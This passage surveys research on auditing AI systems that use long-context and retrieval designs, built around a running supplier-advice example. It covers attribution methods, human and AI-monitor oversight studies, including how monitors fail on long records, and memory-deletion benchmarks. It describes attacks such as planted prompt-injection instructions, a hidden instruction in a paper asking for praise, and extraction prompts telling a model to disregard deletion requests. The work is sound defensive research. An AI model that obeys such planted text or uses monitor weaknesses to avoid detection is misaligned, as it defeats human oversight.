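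Later work makes that harder, because the heads that do the copying change from token to token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that about 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were copying at any one token, but 238 of the 1,024 heads took part at least once. *DySCO* (2026) still puts retrieval heads at under 5% of the total, which is compatible with this result because a few heads copy often and many copy occasionally. When Lin and colleagues switched off the heads active at each step, the model almost completely lost the ability to retrieve the hidden sentence. Switching off an equal number from the fixed list did far less harm. An auditor who watched only the usual heads would therefore miss part of the copying.

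The definition also covers only word-for-word copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads that paraphrase a passage or reason about it. The supplier assistant's advice is an example of such reasoning, because the credit report never says "do not renew".

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) selects attention heads by experiment instead of by counting copies. The researchers replaced the evidence in 90 labeled examples with material from another document and chose the heads whose attention to that spot dropped most. On long documents with text and images, these heads located the evidence in about 2 seconds, while asking the same model to cite took 16 seconds and was clearly less accurate. However, the researchers scored the method by whether the evidence it found supports the answer, which measures citation correctness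 rather than faithfulness.

### The mechanism behind a citation

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026) examines a model's internals at the point where it either cites a source or doesn't. One of the two researchers, Maria Heuss, had also worked on the planting test. They use activation patching, in which they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy the output of one internal component from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run then shows the first run's behavior.

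They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions such as what the capital of Uganda is. In one run the prompt contained a document with the answer, and in the other an irrelevant document. Once the model had answered, they compared how strongly it preferred opening a citation bracket to ending the sentence. The effect of a patch is

(patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant),

where each term is that preference in the run named. A score of 1 means that copying the one component produced the whole difference between the two runs.

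Multiple components together determine whether the model produces a citation. In the first layer, the model processes the word "Uganda" in the document and marks a match when the same word appears in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, swapping the model's internal state at that word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Components in layers 10 to 20 then pass the signal along, and later ones raise the probability of the citation bracket. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behavior, while restoring any single head brought back only 10 to 30%. The state at the answer, where one would expect a faithful citation to originate, was not among the strongest influences.

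The researchers could also increase or decrease citation by scaling the components' outputs. Multiplying them by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on answer accuracy, and multiplying them by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On HotpotQA, a factor of 1.3 raised the number of correct answers with exactly the right citations from 4 to 124 out of 6,808, which is still under 2%.

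A developer could therefore make a model cite more without making it rely more on its documents. These results come from one model with 8 billion weights. If larger models work the same way, a document that repeats the supplier's name would attract citations whether or not it shaped the advice. The inference that the model answers and cites separately is tentative, because the researchers did not trace how the model reaches its answer. Amplifying the components on HotpotQA also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so these components may not be only for citing.

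### Crediting whole paragraphs

Patching single components becomes unmanageable when the prompt is long. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) reduce the number of items to examine. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Another model describes each feature in words, such as "stock investment advice". Researchers usually extract features for every token. Der and colleagues first average the internal states over a whole conversation turn or paragraph, then extract at most 128 features from the average.

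They link these features in an attribution graph, where each arrow is an estimate of how much a feature in one place raises or lowers a feature elsewhere or the output. With the four layers they used, the 200 supplier documents would produce about 100,000 possible features to examine. With one set of features per token, there would be about 410 million.

As a test, they wrote a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) with 12 paragraphs, each containing a different rule. They then asked Qwen-2.5-7B eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph, and measured how much of the system prompt's influence came from that paragraph. The table shows four of the eight questions.

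| Question | Paragraph it was aimed at | Share with a neutral request | Increase with the question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's name and maker | Its identity | 20.2% | 1.8 |
| A user who feels hopeless | Give a crisis hotline number | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| 347 multiplied by 28 | Show the steps in math problems | 6.2% | 0.8 |
| Fish near coral reefs | Expertise in marine biology | 13.8% | 0.3 |

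The share rose in all eight cases, so the method detects a real effect, but the increases are tiny. For the multiplication request, the paragraph on math got 7.0% of the credit, less than the 8.3% an equal split among the 12 paragraphs would give it. The identity paragraph got 20% even when the request had nothing to do with identity. An auditor could not identify the source just by picking the paragraph with the most credit, and would need a neutral request for comparison.

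To check the arrows, Der and colleagues artificially pushed features up in 300 conversations. Nearly all of the strongest arrows had the right direction, but their sizes matched the measured effects less well as conversations got longer. Averaging also loses detail. The averaged features described a text's subject more fully, but a judge using them to pick the right text out of ten succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the best per-token version. In the supplier file, the credit report and the bank's letter would probably share a feature for company debt, although the debt is unpaid in one and settled in the other.

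### Influence through the model's own words

Most attribution methods link an answer directly to the prompt, so they can miss influence that passes through sentences the model wrote earlier in the answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025) trace influence through those sentences with a method called CAGE, described in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*.

It starts from any existing way of scoring influence, and applies it to every sentence the model writes, counting the model's earlier sentences as possible sources alongside the prompt. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. Suppose the advice owes 80% to the assistant's own sentence about the debt and 20% to the delivery records, and that the sentence about the debt owes 90% to the credit report and 10% to the letter. The credit report then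 gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the credit for the advice, the letter 8% and the delivery records 20%. A direct method would have given the report nothing. If the table **A** holds all the direct shares, the total influence is

**A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … = **A**(**I** − **A**)⁻¹,

where **I** is the identity matrix and each further power adds the routes with one more sentence in between.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original answer became less likely. CAGE beat the direct version of the same scoring method in all 80 comparisons in their main tests. On math problems, it also spread credit more evenly over the sentences needed for the solution, with an average gain of 40%. However, the irrelevant sentences in those problems consisted of the words "Unrelated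 sentence."

CAGE discards negative scores, so if the bank's letter made the advice less likely, an audit using CAGE would not show that effect. CAGE also rescales the prompt's shares to add up to 100%, which leaves no share for the model's weights. If the assistant remembered the debt from training, CAGE would still divide all the credit among the documents. Walker and Ewetz tried allowing negative scores and dropping the rescaling, and both changes made the results substantially worse.

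### The retriever's reasons

In a retrieval design, the search comes before any of this, and its record is exact. Anyone with the same embedding model and the same version of the store can rerun the query and get the same scores. But a score is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

*s* = **q** · **d** / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖),

and a value of 0.83 for the credit report and 0.79 for the bank's letter gives no reason that a person can read.

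Keyword search lets an auditor see why a passage was or wasn't found. BM25, the standard method, scores a passage by adding up a contribution from each word it shares with the query, and rare words count for more. Suppose an assistant searched for "unpaid debt" and a bank's letter said that a supplier had "settled its obligations in full". An auditor could see at once that the two phrases have no words in common, but the search would still miss the letter. Keyword search also misses more than vector search does. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) compared the two on a large set of real search queries. On a scale where 1 means that the right passage always comes first, BM25 scored 0.183 and the embedding model SimLM scored 0.411.

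Park and colleagues then tried to make the vectors readable. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors of 8.8 million passages and had a language model describe the resulting concepts, for example "Economic inflation definition and causes". People who saw only a passage's concepts picked that passage out of ten 94% of the time. When shown a query and two passages with their concepts, they correctly predicted which passage the retriever had ranked higher in 90–94% of cases.

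Even so, the concepts don't capture everything in the vectors. When the researchers rebuilt the vectors from the concepts alone, the search score fell from 0.411 to 0.328, and the lost information could easily decide whether the bank's letter ranks fifth or sixth. Using more concepts per passage raised the score to 0.371 but made the individual concepts less clear. Park and colleagues also built a search engine that ranks passages by the concepts themselves, as BM25 ranks them by words. Its best version scored 0.368. With this retriever, the auditor could list the concepts that put the credit report above the letter, and the list would account for the whole score. It seems a reasonable choice where oversight matters more than the last few points of accuracy.

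In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) look for meanings that a passage only implies, such as what it could be useful for. For a query about Marx's theory of profit, an ordinary sparse autoencoder gave "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" as the explanation for the match, while theirs gave "Surplus value and capitalist profit". To test the explanations, they erased features from a passage's vector. Erasing the features shared by the passage and the query lowered the passage's similarity to the query on all seven datasets, while erasing other features did not.

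The German data protection authorities' view that nobody can reconstruct the reasons for a vector is now slightly too strong, but these explanations are still approximations written by another model. An auditor with a single disputed passage can more simply reword the bank's letter, recompute its vector and see which change would have brought the letter into the top five.

### Access to the weights

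Reading attention weights or patching components requires running the model oneself, so outsiders cannot use these methods directly on closed models. CAGE can also start from removal scores, which require only token probabilities, but it needs the model's full reasoning, which some providers withhold.

Wang and colleagues propose using an open model as a stand-in for the model that wrote an answer. They ran AttnTrace on Llama-3.1-8B to trace answers that other models had written under attack. It found 92% of the planted instructions for GPT-5's answers, compared with 93% for Llama's own. In another test, GPT-4o-mini reviewed an 18,350-word paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise the paper. Tracing the review with Llama took 36 seconds and ranked the segment containing the instruction first.

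But the attention weights in these tests come from Llama, so they show how Llama connects GPT-5's answer to the documents, not how GPT-5 did. The two match when a planted text practically dictates the answer, but they could differ when the decision is close or when only one of the models learned about the supplier's debt in training. It is safer to use a stand-in model only to find suspect passages, which the auditor then removes from the original model's prompt. The tests with planted instructions provide evidence about GPT-5 itself, because it gave the attacker's answer 60% of the time before the researchers removed the five passages Llama had picked out, and never afterwards.

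Stand-in models suit retrieval better than long context. Any open model can read five passages, but Llama-3.1-8B, with a window of 128,000 tokens, cannot hold the supplier file or even the 80 documents that AttnTrace would select at a time. The auditor would have to select about 20 documents at a time, which would more often separate passages that matter only together.

The retriever is easier to study from outside. The methods of Park and Cai and their colleagues need only the vectors, which an embedding service returns to its customers. A company that runs its own store can apply these methods without the embedding model's weights, but one that uses a hosted search tool may get back only passages and scores.

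## Tests of human reviewers and AI monitors

Most people who oversee an AI system do it by reading. A person looks at the answer and its sources, or a monitor (a model or program that flags bad behavior) reads the system's record. The record should be complete, containing everything the model read, and usable, so that a reviewer can find a problem in the time available. The full prompt for the supplier advice is complete but too long to read, while the five retrieved passages are short but leave out the bank's letter.

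### How often people open sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight hard two-choice questions each, with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, though the participants did not know this. Half of the answers came with an explanation, and half came with links to three real web pages, most of them accurate.

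People opened a link in about 26% of the cases that offered links, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. The table shows how often people's own final answers were right.

| Theta's answer came with | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

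An explanation made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links alone helped in both cases. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may be because more careful people clicked more often. Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong without help, so the 63% error rate among people who opened a link is probably higher than it would be in everyday use.

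Citations can also raise trust when nobody checks them. In Ding, Facciani and colleagues' *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted each answer. Some saw no citations, some saw one, and some saw five. The citations pointed either to relevant web pages or to random pages found for someone else's question. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Relevant citations raised trust further, but five citations raised it no more than one did.

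The participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), although they could see a citation's address by hovering over it. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but the study cannot show whether doubt led to checking or checking led to doubt. Citations raised trust even though none of them could faithfully show what ChatGPT had based its answer on, since the researchers had found even the relevant pages by searching the web after the answer was written.

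Ouyang and Narechania (2026) found similar results in a smaller study of commercial chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*. They asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

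People often check evidence when it is right in front of them. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, each with two documents that opened in the same window. 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Written explanations reduced this checking. Without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% for the two kinds of explanation tested. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people who used the evidence relied less on the AI's advice and were more confident in their decisions.

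The task also encouraged checking, since participants had to decide whether the AI's verdict was good enough to use. But convenience probably explains much of the difference. This favors retrieval, because five passages fit next to an answer, unlike 200 documents. A long-context system could also display short excerpts if it had a way to select the right ones.

### Excerpts compared with whole documents

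In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) directly compared excerpts with full texts. They asked 162 people to check 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, a second saw three paragraphs chosen by keyword search, and a third saw another model's explanation of the answer.

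| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last row follows from the two above it. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong and people caught a share *c* of them, then

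correct judgments − answers accepted = 0.3*c* − 0.3(1 − *c*) = 0.6*c* − 0.3.

The overall difference in correct judgments was small enough to be chance, but the groups differed widely in how many errors they caught. People who read the AI explanation accepted most of the wrong answers and trusted the AI more. The group with three paragraphs caught about as many errors as the group with the full article and needed less time. By the same arithmetic, however, the three-paragraph group rejected about 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for readers of the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to reject an answer when the excerpts are not enough to confirm it.

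When answers summarized or listed several points, reviewers were more accurate with the full article than with excerpts, although the difference between the full article and three paragraphs was not statistically significant. Irons and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people worked faster with retrieved passages but missed more key information. The supplier advice draws on many documents, so it is closer to a summary or list than to an answer about where a study took place.

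The experiment's search looked for paragraphs that matched the finished answer, whereas a retriever picks passages before the model writes. The result is therefore about how to display sources and applies to both long-context and retrieval designs. The full articles were short enough to check in under a minute. Irons and colleagues dropped participants who seldom opened the material, so the accuracy figures apply only to people who opened it more often.

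Excerpts can mislead when they show only one side. In Chu, Wang and colleagues' *eTracer* (2026), 30 people decided whether to cite sentences from AI answers unchanged. The sources contained evidence both for and against 20 of the 35 sentences, so the right decision was not to cite those unchanged. People got 27.9% of these decisions right when they had the whole documents without highlighting, and 23.4% when a click highlighted the supporting evidence in green, which is not a significant difference. They got 51.9% right when the click also highlighted the contradicting evidence in red.

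Human annotators had chosen the highlights, so an automatic tool would probably help less. Even with correct highlights, people missed nearly half of the conflicts. Chu and colleagues suspect that green highlights alone make the evidence look complete, but their study was too small to confirm this.

In the supplier case, a tool would mark the credit report green and the bank's letter red. With long context, the letter is in the prompt, so the tool could find and highlight it. With retrieval, a tool that looked only at the five passages would have nothing to mark red, and would have to search the store again for evidence against the answer. Chu and colleagues' model for detecting contradictions correctly labeled 18 of the 24 naturally occurring ones in its test documents. It processes about 8,000 tokens at a time, so it would need at least 100 runs to cover the supplier file.

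### Reviewing the work of agents

The record of an agent's work is harder to check than a single answer because an error can occur at any step. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used or reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps with explanations and screenshots.

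One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Six times, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer. The estimate was in the record, but the participants found the record long and repetitive.

The second study tested three ways of summarizing the record. People recognized the agent's wrong results 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the displays. People who missed an error often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

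In the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements to the full record. People who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271, but overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. With this clearer display, people who wrongly accepted a result were more confident in their decision, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6.

Every participant in this last study thought the agent had not searched thoroughly enough on at least one task. One said it was possible to check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. An auditor with five retrieved passages has the same difficulty.

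People may read even less in practice than in experiments. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers, who said they oversee agents with spot checks and rules of thumb. Spot checks work well for finding frequent errors but can easily miss a single bad document. An auditor who reads ten of the 200 supplier documents at random has a 5% chance of reading the credit report.

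### What a monitor can learn from one record

An AI monitor can read much faster than a person, but some questions can't be answered from a single record, however short it is. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studied one such question, in which an AI service holds private data for several customers and the monitor has to decide whether an answer gave one customer another's data. If a customer asks for their delivery address and receives a plausible one, the record can look the same whether the address is theirs or a stranger's. The way to find out is to rerun the request with the other customer's data changed and see whether the answer changes.

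The auditor's question about the credit report is of the same kind, which is why removal experiments need a second run.

Xu used a standard result to work out how well any monitor could do with one record:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks the monitor blocks and the share of clean records it approves, so guessing scores 50%. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the records with leaks differ as a group from those without. It is 0 if the two groups look identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.5, the best possible monitor would score 75%.

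Nine models served as monitors, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both old by late-2026 standards. When a single record contained no usable signal, they scored about 50%, as the formula requires. But they also averaged only 60.9% on obvious leaks, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, while a 20-line program caught every leak of this kind. Telling seven of the models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

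Xu then gave the monitors more information, with and without an explicit rule for comparing it.

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without a rule | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Records of two runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the first row, the monitors with a rule had to imagine the second run. They predicted its value correctly only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had already seen. The third row covers only six of the models. More information helped a little on its own and much more when the monitor knew what to compare, so completeness alone does not make a record usable.

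### Monitors on longer records

To test the effect of length, Xu placed the same task in artificial agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. With one record, average scores stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length because the record contained no usable signal.

When seven monitors were given two runs and a rule, their average score declined smoothly as the sessions grew longer, but no single monitor followed that pattern. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points, falling from almost perfect on the shortest sessions to barely better than chance on the longest. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points.

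Suppose two of seven monitors lose 39 points each and the other five do not change. The average falls by only 11 points, but a company that had chosen one of the two would be left with a monitor that hardly works. Scores on short sessions did not predict which monitors would fail, so a company has to test its own monitor on records as long as the ones it will read.

Other measurements show a more general decline. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge each step of an agent's work. On the longest quarter of the records, models were 4 to 13 points less accurate at judging individual steps and 11 to 22 points less accurate at finding the first error. Frontier models generally lost less accuracy than small open ones, and a version of Gemini that reasons before answering stayed fairly stable.

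*DeFA* (2026) presents a method for finding the step that caused an agent to fail. The method named the exact step in 45.8% of records with 11 to 32 steps, but in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps. The other methods tested did worse at every length.

Unlike Xu's experiment, these two results do not isolate the effect of length, because long records often come from harder tasks. A random guess is also less likely to pick the right step in a longer record, with a 5% chance for 20 steps and about 1% for 80. Even so, if the supplier review took 100 steps, a monitor might correctly detect that something had gone wrong but be unable to identify where.

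A long history can also make the monitored system less accurate. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models had to track changing information over 100 turns. When they kept the full history, their accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns. Their replies stayed about as coherent and became more stable, so monitors that used such signs gave no reliable warning.

Accuracy held up when the models worked from a verified summary of the current state instead. The study recommends keeping such information outside the transcript, which supports using external memory. But it is still unknown whether models can keep and verify such summaries themselves. An assistant's unchecked note that the supplier has unresolved debts would be wrong, even though it would be short and easy to read.

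### Whether a log of searches helps a monitor

A retrieval system can also give a monitor its search log. The citations users see are a poor substitute for the log. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chat systems cited between 1.7% and 34% of the web addresses their searches returned for real users, depending on the system.

None of these studies tested whether a monitor catches more errors with a log of retrieval calls. The closest evidence is Xu's test, which gave monitors the customer's true stored value, roughly what a log entry would contain. All six monitors scored perfectly when they had a rule, but without one they averaged 68.2%, and one scored 49%, no better than guessing. A log would therefore probably help most if the monitor also had a specific comparison to make, such as checking each figure in the advice against the retrieved passages.

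Xu did not use a real memory system, and the stored value in the test was always correct. The credit report, by contrast, is out of date, but a monitor that compared the advice with the log would find the debt in both and approve the advice.

A narrow rule also misses problems it doesn't check for. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested item across two runs, they caught 99.7% of the leaks in that item but only 1.4% of those elsewhere in the answer. When they looked for any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of the clean sessions. The same could happen with a retrieval log. A rule that checked for matching figures would miss the bank's letter, while a rule that flagged every unread passage about the supplier would flag almost every answer.

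A more useful rule might have the monitor search the store for evidence against the answer and flag any that the model had not read. To test this, researchers could give the same monitor the same answers with and without the log. The answers should include some errors that come from passages the model read and some that come from the retriever leaving passages out, because a log that helps the monitor catch the first kind may not help it catch the second.

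## Benchmarks of deletion and correction

Suppose the auditor finds that the old credit report did lead to the advice, and the company wants to remove the report's influence. An administrator can delete the report from the store. The purchasing manager can tell the assistant in conversation to forget the debt. If the model learned about the debt in training, engineers can try to change the weights so that the model no longer states it. People call all three forgetting, but each works on a different part of the system, and a system that does well at one may do badly at another.

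The test also has to match the claim. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, point out that an assistant may stop using a fact but keep the summaries and skills it built from that fact. Questioning the assistant can show that it no longer uses the fact, but to show that nothing remains, testers have to inspect the derived artifacts and test again after someone restores old data or the assistant writes new memories.

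### Requests to forget in conversation

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* tests both designs on requests made in conversation. Its benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 invented dialogues between a user and an assistant, spread over 746 sessions. The shortest dialogues have about 100 turns, and the longest has 3,500, or about 379,000 tokens. The users make 135 requests to forget something. Some concern a single fact, such as a medical examination in December 2024. Others concern several facts, a whole category such as finance, or everything from a certain month. A user may also ask the assistant to drop a conclusion it could only have inferred, or to replace an old preference with a new one.

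An assistant that never stored a fact would appear to have forgotten it perfectly. To rule this out, the researchers gave each dialogue a control version, in which small talk takes the place of the request and the assistant's reply. A system normally earns credit for forgetting only if it can state the fact after the control version and reports not having it after the real one. (For a replacement, it has to give the new value.)

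The researchers also asked about unrelated facts, which the system should have kept, and about new facts of the same type, which it should still be able to learn. Finally, they tried to extract each forgotten fact in five ways: an indirect question, a role-play, an instruction to disregard earlier deletion requests, a yes-or-no guess, and a question that approached the fact through related ones. The overall score is

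√(forgetting × attacks resisted) × √(preservation × relearning).

A system that wipes its whole memory scores zero, and so does one that forgets nothing.

The table shows four of the seven systems. Full context is a long-context design that puts the whole transcript in the prompt. Plain retrieval stores every turn and fetches five. Mem0 extracts facts from the conversation, and LangMem keeps notes that a model can edit or remove. The first figure in each cell is for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and the second is for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

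| | Full context | Plain retrieval | Mem0 | LangMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could state the facts in the control version | 84.4 / 75.0% | 75.9 / 72.8% | 89.7 / 87.9% | 50.4 / 92.0% |
| Forgot the facts on request | 26.8 / 53.6% | 14.7 / 12.5% | 8.5 / 17.0% | 37.9 / 40.6% |
| Preserved unrelated facts | 73.3 / 46.0% | 67.3 / 64.7% | 80.0 / 86.7% | 20.0 / 74.0% |
| Learned new facts | 98.2 / 100% | 71.1 / 71.1% | 77.2 / 71.1% | 78.9 / 89.5% |
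| Resisted attacks | 27.6 / 32.9% | 12.9 / 11.8% | 4.7 / 12.6% | 25.6 / 35.7% |
| Overall score | 23.1 / 28.5 | 9.5 / 8.2 | 4.9 / 11.5 | 12.4 / 31.0 |
| Requests passed | 0 / 0.7% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 1.5% |

A system passed a request only if it correctly answered every question about that request and all three questions about unrelated facts in the same dialogue. The best result was 1.5%, or two of 135 requests. No system passed any requests with a third model, Qwen3-32B.

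This measure is very strict. A request about one fact involves about 11 questions, so a system that answered each correctly 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 31% of such requests. In addition, an attack counts as resisted only if it worked on the control version, so a model that refuses a trick question in both versions gets no credit. The separate scores are a better guide than the pass rate, but they are also low.

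Most systems failed because they treated the request as ordinary text. Plain retrieval has no way to delete anything, so it embeds the request and stores it next to the fact. LightMem edits its store only offline, and SimpleMem never edits a note after writing it. Mem0 could have deleted the fact, because it uses a model to compare each new turn with similar stored facts and decide whether to add, update or delete. But when users asked Mem0 with GPT-5.6-Luna to forget facts one at a time, it forgot none of them, and its failed answers usually repeated the information word for word.

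*Reglos* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the step that extracts memories treated "please forget that I take sertraline" as a request to remember and stored it with emphasis. The assistant got none of nine test cases right. A patch added a retraction step, which leaves a marker for the deleted item, and a rule against relying on anything listed as forgotten. The assistant then got eight of the nine right, and 12 of 14 on a separate set. The rule works only if the model has a list of what to ignore, so the patch may be closer to suppressing a fact than to erasing it.

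Other systems deleted too much. LangMem's removal function is off by default, and BEMULA turned it on. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem deleted facts that nobody had mentioned, including a street address, and answered only 20% of the questions about unrelated facts. Poor storage was partly responsible, since LangMem could state only half of the target facts even in the control version. With DeepSeek's model, it preserved 74% of the unrelated facts. A company therefore cannot judge a memory product without testing it with the model it plans to use.

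The full-context system had no store to edit, so it could forget a fact only by following the deletion instruction in the transcript. It did this better than plain retrieval, probably because the instruction and the fact were in the same prompt. DeepSeek's model often applied the instruction too broadly. In 66 of its 81 failures on unrelated facts, it answered that it didn't have the information. Because the deleted fact was still in the prompt, another instruction could also bring it back. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the full-context system resisted only 9.7% of the attacks that told it to disregard deletion requests. Mem0 revealed deleted facts even without such an instruction, resisting only 2.4% of the indirect questions.

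In the supplier case, then, neither design offers much protection if the manager just asks the assistant to forget the debt. Requests covering a category or a period were the hardest, and a request to forget everything about the supplier's finances would cover a category.

BEMULA tests what happens when a user has only the conversation, so it never calls a system's delete function. It therefore does not test deletion by an operator, and Mem0's scores are not evidence that its delete function fails. GPT-5.6-Luna generated the dialogues and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded the answers, although both were among the models under test. A human annotator agreed with the grader on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

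### Deletion of the stored record

*AfterDeleteBench* covers deletion by an operator. Its two test sets each have 200 invented profiles, and each profile contains a secret code. The software stores the records and joins their text into a summary. It then deletes the record with the secret and verifies that the record is gone, but leaves the summary unchanged. A matched profile that never contained the secret goes through the same steps. Qwen2.5-7B then answers questions from what remains.

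One direct question recovered the deleted secret in 68.0% of cases on one test set and 64.0% on the other. A fixed script of up to ten questions recovered it in 73.5% and 74.5%. No method recovered a secret from the matched profiles or from a memory that kept separate records without a summary. Extra questions added little, since 3,081 of the 3,088 recoveries across all the questioning methods came on the first question.

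The high rate is unsurprising because the summary was a word-for-word copy. In a quarter of the profiles, the parts of the secret were spread over several records, and the model never combined them. In the other profiles, one question recovered the secret 91% and 85% of the time.

A separate experiment is more informative because no complete copy of the code survived. Each code had a region, a word and a number. The researchers stored these parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three small models rebuilt the code in 62–99% of cases, although a text search for it would have found nothing. When the researchers left out the number, no model could rebuild the code, but the models still revealed the other two parts in most cases. Similarly, if the company deleted the credit report but kept one note naming the lender and another with the amount, the assistant could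 reconstruct the debt.

The main experiment put all the remaining memory in the prompt, as a long-context design would. When a retriever chose half of the entries instead, one question still recovered the secret in 66.5% and 59.5% of cases. Retrieval gave little protection here, probably because a question about the secret matches a summary that contains it. The benchmark did not test a retriever that picks five passages out of 1,800, which would be far more selective.

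Recovery fell to zero when the software also withdrew every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilt it from the other records. This required a complete provenance record, which the benchmark had by design but a real system may lack. A filter stopped the exact code from entering memory again, but the script still recovered the code in 73.5% of cases, and the model still produced it in 68.0% of fresh sessions.

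The experiment also shows how an audit can go wrong. Two models at first scored zero, apparently a perfect result, but the scoring program looked for the answer in a different field from the one the prompt had specified. In a later test with the same mismatch, the official score was again zero, but one model's raw replies contained the secret in 77 of 104 cases and the other's in 78. An auditor should read some of the raw replies before certifying a deletion.

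*Forget the Lineage* (2026) gives a small example of a dependency closure. On Monday, Alice tells an agent her new door code. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a note that Alice has a new code, and on Tuesday it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. Alice's message, the summary, the note and the profile must all be deleted, even though the note doesn't contain the code. Ding and colleagues list retrieved traces, cached prompts, memories shared with other agents and learned procedures as other places where a copy may survive.

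### What remains in the embeddings

The vector a retriever uses to find a passage is also a derived artifact. If an operator deletes the text but leaves the vector in the index, part of the meaning remains. Park and colleagues' work on readable vectors showed that people can often recognize a passage from the concepts in its vector. Someone with the leftover vector could also embed a few guesses about the deleted text and see which is closest to that vector.

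In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang and colleagues tested whether an old index affects answers. They deleted medical exam questions from an agent's store, then asked it those questions. It got 88.3% right when they removed only the entries, 82.7% when they rebuilt the vector index, and 72.0% when they rebuilt the whole memory from the material they wanted to keep. Accuracy on the other questions stayed at 88–89%. These are averages of three runs that varied by several points, so the size of the index's effect is uncertain. The results still suggest that an operator should rebuild the index after a deletion. The researchers' system does so only after more than 100 deletions and relies on a blocklist until then.

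The paper's full method scored 71.3% in this comparison. That score is not good evidence about deletion from the store, because the full method also retrains the model, and the same row of figures appears elsewhere in the paper for a test with 1,000 deletions instead of 100.

### Knowledge in the weights

In Wang and colleagues' medical tests, deletion removed most of the answers the agent was meant to forget from its memory, but the agent could still give many of them. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, it got 85.7% of the questions it was meant to forget right after deletion, down from 89.3% before. Retraining the weights without changing the memory lowered this to 74.3%, and doing both lowered it to 73.0%.

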